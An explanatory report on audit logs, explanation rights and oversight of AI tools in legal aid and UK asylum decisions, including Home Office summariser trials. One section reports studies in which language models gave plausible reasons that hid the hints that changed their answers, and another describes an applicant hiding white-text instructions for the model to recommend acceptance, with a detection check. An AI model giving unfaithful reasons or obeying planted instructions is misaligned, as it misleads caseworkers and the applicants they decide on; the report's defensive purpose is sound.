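The tool went wrong because it relied on an old report and could not read a newer video. The charity can fix this by stopping the pathway whenever the tool cannot open a file. If the log recorded only the recommendation and the decision, the charity would know that a caseworker had overridden the tool but not what to fix.

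The log should contain copies of the documents as they stood that day, since a link may later lead to a different version. It should also contain the tool's actual output, because nobody can run the case again on a model that the supplier has retired. Microsoft's Azure service regularly replaces models, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, a paper by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

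Records of when a caseworker opened each document are useful but easy to misread. Opening a report doesn't prove that she read it, but if she never opened it, she must have relied on a summary or on nothing. Staff should know that the system records this, and managers should not use it to rank them by speed.

One way to test the log is to give someone outside the team the log entries for ten closed cases and ask how each case reached its result. If that person cannot explain two of them, the log is incomplete.

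### Confidentiality, privilege and retention

An audit log collects a person's health, finances and legal weaknesses in one place. A landlord's lawyer could use an entry showing that a charity put a tenant's chances at 45% because she could not prove that a phone call took place. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential legal advice from the other side and from the court. In England, the protection for legal advice covers advice from lawyers but not from other advisers, so an assessment by a funder's analyst may be unprotected unless litigation is already in prospect. An organisation should store its view of the merits separately from the facts, so that it can release one without the other.

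Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives Client Confidentiality And Legal Privilege* describes a ruling by the UK tribunal that hears immigration appeals. The judges observed that putting confidential documents into a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They saw no such risk in closed tools that don't release the information, such as Microsoft Copilot.

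It is unclear how fully the lawyers argued this point, so later courts may refine it. The tribunal's phrase "open-source" is also confusing, because in software it usually describes a program that anyone can download. A body that runs such a model on its own computers does not send the documents to anyone else. It is more useful to ask who receives the documents and what they may do with them.

Data protection law sets no fixed period for keeping a log, but a body must delete personal data that it no longer needs. In England, people usually have up to three months to ask a court to review a public body's decision and six years to sue for negligence. A body could reasonably keep the main log for six years and the record of what staff opened for one year. Many services delete refused enquiries first, which is a mistake because the people they refused are the most likely to bring a challenge.

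### The applicant, the auditor and the public

Suppose the caseworker had followed the recommendation and refused the tenant. The refusal letter should give a reason she can easily answer, such as "We refused because the engineer's report of 9 November says the boiler works. If it has failed since then, phone us or send a photo by 20 November." A letter saying only "Your application does not meet our merits criteria" would give her nothing to answer. The letter should also tell her that an AI tool helped to assess her case and include the facts the tool recorded so that she can correct them, but it doesn't need to give the model's release number.

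Auditors need the whole log, including the release number. They should be able to choose cases at random, including ones where nobody complained, and find every refusal made under a particular criterion and version. They will see privileged material, so the body should agree with them in writing that they will keep it confidential and that their access does not waive the client's privilege.

The public needs to know that the tool exists, what it is for, which criteria it applies and how well it works. For example, a charity could publish this every three months: "The tool recommended refusing 450 of 1,500 applications. Caseworkers accepted 70 of the 450. Experts checked 300 of the other 380 and found four that we should have accepted." The charity should leave out any breakdown detailed enough for a neighbour to identify someone.

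### Why a model's explanation may not be its reason

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is an unreliable way to fill in the log. The model will produce a fluent reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this with multiple-choice questions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They placed worked examples before each question and arranged the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

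Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave such models hints about the answer and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned them (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better. But a legal aid body cannot tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons are the ones that affected the assessment. A model might mark down an applicant because her account is badly spelled, but give as its reason a document that really is missing.

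People also give reasons that differ from their motives. The law deals with this by holding decision-makers to the reasons they give, which an applicant can then challenge. A model's explanation can help a caseworker in the same way if she checks it and adopts it as her own reason. It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know why the tool refuses so many people with poor English.

For that purpose, the body should record things it can check:

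- the exact input, instructions and output
- the passage cited for each criterion, after a program has confirmed that the words appear in the document
- what happens to the answer when someone removes that passage and runs the case again

As with forecasts, running the tool with and without a piece of evidence shows whether it affected the result, and repeating the runs allows for chance. If the tool recommended refusal in the boiler case in all ten runs with the engineer's report but in only one of ten without it, the report clearly affected the result. At five cents a run, the price per use of the Missouri tool, doing 20 runs for each of 150 proposed refusals a month would cost $150 a month. The test can miss a document's effect when another document contains the same fact, because removing only one leaves that fact in the evidence.

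### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

Four articles of the EU AI Act deal with records and explanations for high-risk systems, which probably include the AI tools of a public legal aid board.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life |
| 13 | Developer | Supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output and how to collect the logs |
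| 26 | Body using the system | Assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it helps to make decisions about them |
| 86 | Body using the system | Explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

The automatic logs are only part of an audit log. They may record that the system ran at 23:05 with a certain file, but they will not normally include the caseworker's phone call or her reasons. Six months is also too short a retention period for many legal challenges.

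Article 86 is valuable because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the tool's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a caseworker turned down a tenant after seeing a low score, the tenant could ask what part the score played.

The EU has postponed the duties in Articles 12, 13 and 26, among others, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so a board should not assume it can wait until then to prepare its explanations.

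#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice described what that right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too poor a risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that rating, but the agency cited trade secrets.

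The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

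This judgment complements SCHUFA, which treated a score as a decision when someone else relies on it heavily. For a legal aid applicant, a useful explanation might be: "We estimated your chance of winning at 42%. With written proof that you told your landlord, the estimate would have been 55%." The legal aid body has to get the second figure by changing that fact and running the tool again, because a language model asked to guess the difference will give a plausible answer that may not match the tool's result.

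The judgment does not bind courts in the UK, although they may take it into account.

#### The UK's transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is mainly meant to inform the public. Government departments fill in a standard form that describes what a tool does, why they use it, what data it needs, who is responsible for it and how people oversee it. The government publishes the forms in a searchable register called *algorithmic transparency records*.

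Central government departments must use the standard, with some exemptions, as must certain public bodies at arm's length from ministers. The duty comes from government policy, not an Act of Parliament. It should cover a recommendation tool at the Legal Aid Agency, which is part of the Ministry of Justice. A private charity could use the form voluntarily. A record doesn't explain an applicant's own case to her, but her lawyer can use it to work out what to ask about.

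#### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court has considered a judge's use of a public chatbot to help decide a case. In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena was hearing an appeal about an autistic child whose family wanted his health insurer to waive fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether such a claim should succeed. He ruled for the child and copied the questions and answers into his judgment.

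In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that a judge who used ChatGPT had not violated the right to a fair process. He had set out his own reasons, based on the law and earlier cases, before he turned to the chatbot, so it had not replaced him. But the Court warned that AI cannot take over a judge's reasoning about facts, evidence and law, and said that judges who use it must disclose this and check its output. The Court also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

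The judge's openness made this review possible, because without the transcript nobody would have known what to examine. But the order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which a judge thought. A provisional decision saved at 09:52, a minute before the recommendation appeared, is better evidence.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK Home Office took almost the opposite approach with two AI tools for asylum cases. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official who decides the claim and may not have conducted the interview. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's information about conditions in each country.

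Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say the search tool was fully in use from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is several generations old. Both write new text instead of only retrieving passages, so either can leave out an important fact without any sign that it is missing.

#### The official trials

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots between May and December 2024.

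| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Officials using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials working without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists withdrew 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete | Users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries |
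| Users' confidence | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in the tool's accuracy |

If the two savings can be added, they come to an hour per case. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision, so the potential gain is large. But officials reported their own times, and the Home Office chose their units based on availability. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% figure represents about six people.

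Quality reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions with and without each tool. For the summary tool, however, specialists had checked every summary and removed the faulty 9% before officials could use them, so the trial did not measure how faulty summaries affect decisions on claims.

The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved less time as a result.

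#### The argument that their use may be unlawful

Open Rights Group asked three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, to assess the tools. Their opinion, published in March 2026 as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, makes several arguments:

- **Fairness.** People have a right to know that AI is being used on their claim, and to see the summary. The barristers think the failure to tell them is likely to be unlawful.
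- **Relevant evidence.** An official must personally consider everything relevant. If a summary omits a fact and the official relies on it instead of the transcript, the decision may be invalid.
- **Enquiry.** Before adopting a tool, the Home Office must take reasonable steps to find out how accurate it is, whether it is biased and whether something simpler would work.
- **Data protection.** Personal data must be accurate, and people can't correct a summary they do not know about.
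- **Human rights.** The state must rigorously assess whether a person would face torture or inhuman treatment if removed. Inaccurate tools without proper safeguards could make that assessment inadequate.

The first argument is the strongest because the facts behind it are not in dispute. The second depends on whether officials still properly consider all the original material. The barristers accept that using the summary as an aid raises no issue if they do, but suspect that many do not, since it is hard to see how a tool saves reading time if everyone still reads everything. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Officials in the pilot said the summary reminded them what a claim was about, and a reminder could make the full transcript quicker to read.

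The opinion also assumes that the search tool lacks source references, although users found the references sufficient for 82% of queries. It is an argument by lawyers working for a campaign group, and no court has adopted it.

They suggest a good alternative for the transcripts. A tool could label passages about torture, for instance, and direct the official to them. This would save searching time while leaving the applicant's words intact.

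#### The government's answer

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then minister for asylum, said that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks cover whether officials considered every document submitted in support of a claim. Norris also said that the Home Office does not give applicants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this.

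A third question was whether the Home Office had used the government's AI Playbook, which tells departments to be open about their AI systems. Norris answered that the Home Office follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. Alsherif and Deen present this as confirmation that the Home Office did not follow the Playbook. Norris's answer was narrower, but it does not explain why the full launches, which came after the Playbook, could not comply.

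The Home Office assessed the tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots. Norris promised to publish updated equality assessments once the summary tool was in full operation. The search tool had no standard operating procedure, although Norris said caseworkers had received comprehensive training and could report problems to a dedicated inbox.

#### What happened after the launch

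In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported results obtained through MPs' questions and freedom of information requests. Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first check. Of the 56 that went to a second check, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample.

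Open Rights Group emphasises that the specialists checked only 203 cases, about 0.3% of the 70,000 it estimates the Home Office processed in that period. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate of failure at the first check would be roughly 17% to 28%, whether there were 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The bigger problems are that 203 is far too few to show whether the tool does worse for particular languages or nationalities, and that checking a sample does not help the people whose faulty summaries nobody checked.

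The 9% and 22% figures also don't show that the error rate rose, because the two checks used different tests. The pilot's specialists withdrew summaries with missing information. In the later check, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for consistency, according to the rule Illingworth (2026) quotes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Reviewers also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this cannot make it fail. The share of summaries with a serious omission could therefore be higher than either figure.

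Officials had sent only seven reports to the feedback inbox in four months. An official who relies on the summary has no reason to notice an omission. The applicant would notice at once but never sees the summary.

The Home Office has stopped testing the search tool and plans no independent audit of either tool. Neither had an entry in the transparency register by October. According to Illingworth, the Home Office said that development began before the standard became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered their own summarising tools.

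Open Rights Group also found that monthly first decisions had fallen by about 42% since April compared with a year earlier. This fall does not support the claim that the tools speed up the system, but it does not show that they slowed anyone down either, because staffing and policy also affect the total. In its latest reply, the Home Office said that trained specialists make the decisions and that it will publish updated results, according to the Guardian, as cited in UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

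The Home Office could settle the central dispute, over whether officials read the evidence, by keeping an audit log of which pages of the transcript each official opened before deciding. The barristers called for a record of this kind.

### Does publishing the criteria invite gaming?

The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions it gives the summary tool, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. Many bodies have similar worries about publishing criteria such as the three-day heating guide.

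The risk is real, but secrecy offers little protection against it. *Yapay zeka odaklı işe alım sistemleri etnik azınlıkları*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports a survey of 2,000 job seekers in the UK, where employers increasingly use software to screen applications. Only 15% said an employer had told them about the software, yet 66% had tried to trick it, and 13% had hidden keywords in white text on their CVs. More important for legal aid, 31% had not applied for a job they thought they were qualified for because they expected the software to reject them. The survey relies on people's own accounts and concerns jobs, but a tenant who believes that software will refuse her legal aid may also decide not to apply.

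Secrecy also favours people with advisers. A solicitor who has made 50 applications knows what the body looks for, while a tenant applying alone has to guess. In any case, many of the criteria are already in published legislation, and English courts expect public bodies to give people enough notice of a policy to make a meaningful case.

Whether publishing criteria does more good than harm depends on how easily the body can check the facts. Suppose that after a charity publishes its criteria, 60 eligible applicants mention an important fact they would have left out, and 20 others invent one. If routine checks catch 15 of the 20, the charity wrongly accepts five people and avoids wrongly refusing 60. With no checks, it wrongly accepts all 20. The result could be worse if few honest people misunderstand a criterion and nobody can verify it. The charity should rewrite such a criterion to rely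 on recorded evidence, such as a court date or a text message.

A body can publish its criteria while withholding details such as which files it will spot-check, what patterns trigger a fraud enquiry and how it protects the tool from tampering. For example, an applicant could use white text in a document to hide an instruction telling the model to recommend acceptance. To detect this, the body can compare the text the model receives with the text visible on the page and send any mismatch to a caseworker. This check works even if the applicant knows about it.

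### A review that starts from the original file

A challenge is worth little if the reviewer reads the same summary that misled the first caseworker. The body should already have someone new to the case and no recommendation from the tool. The harder part is keeping the tool's earlier output out of the file. The review could work like this:

1. The applicant asks for a review by phone, by letter or online, and corrects the record of facts. If a hearing is close, the body gives her urgent help while it decides.
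2. An administrator prepares a file with the original documents, the applicant's corrections and the version of the criteria that applies. The file leaves out the tool's summary, scores and recommendation, and the first caseworker's reasons.
3. The reviewer reads the documents, contacts the applicant if anything is unclear, and records an answer for each criterion.
4. The reviewer then reads the applicant's challenge and the first decision, and can change an answer if she records why.
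5. The reply deals with each point the applicant raised. If the first decision was wrong, staff search the log for other people refused under the same criterion for the same reason.

The reviewer reads the challenge only at step 4 because it will usually repeat the reasons for the refusal. If 10% of 2,000 applicants refused each year ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes, the reviews will take 150 hours a year.

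Translations and transcripts need the same care as summaries. If software mistranslates "my brother's house was burned" as "my brother burned the house", a reviewer who reads only the translation will repeat the error. The file should include the original recording or text, and an interpreter should check any passage in dispute.

An outside appeal may not provide a completely fresh reading either. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges in the UK's immigration tribunals have been trained to use a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot to summarise case papers and draft timelines. They must not use it to analyse the case, and they remain responsible for the judgment. But if the Home Office and the tribunal each use a model to summarise an asylum seeker's long interview, both summaries could omit the same sentence from the middle. Her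 lawyer can reduce that risk by giving the judge the page number where the sentence appears.
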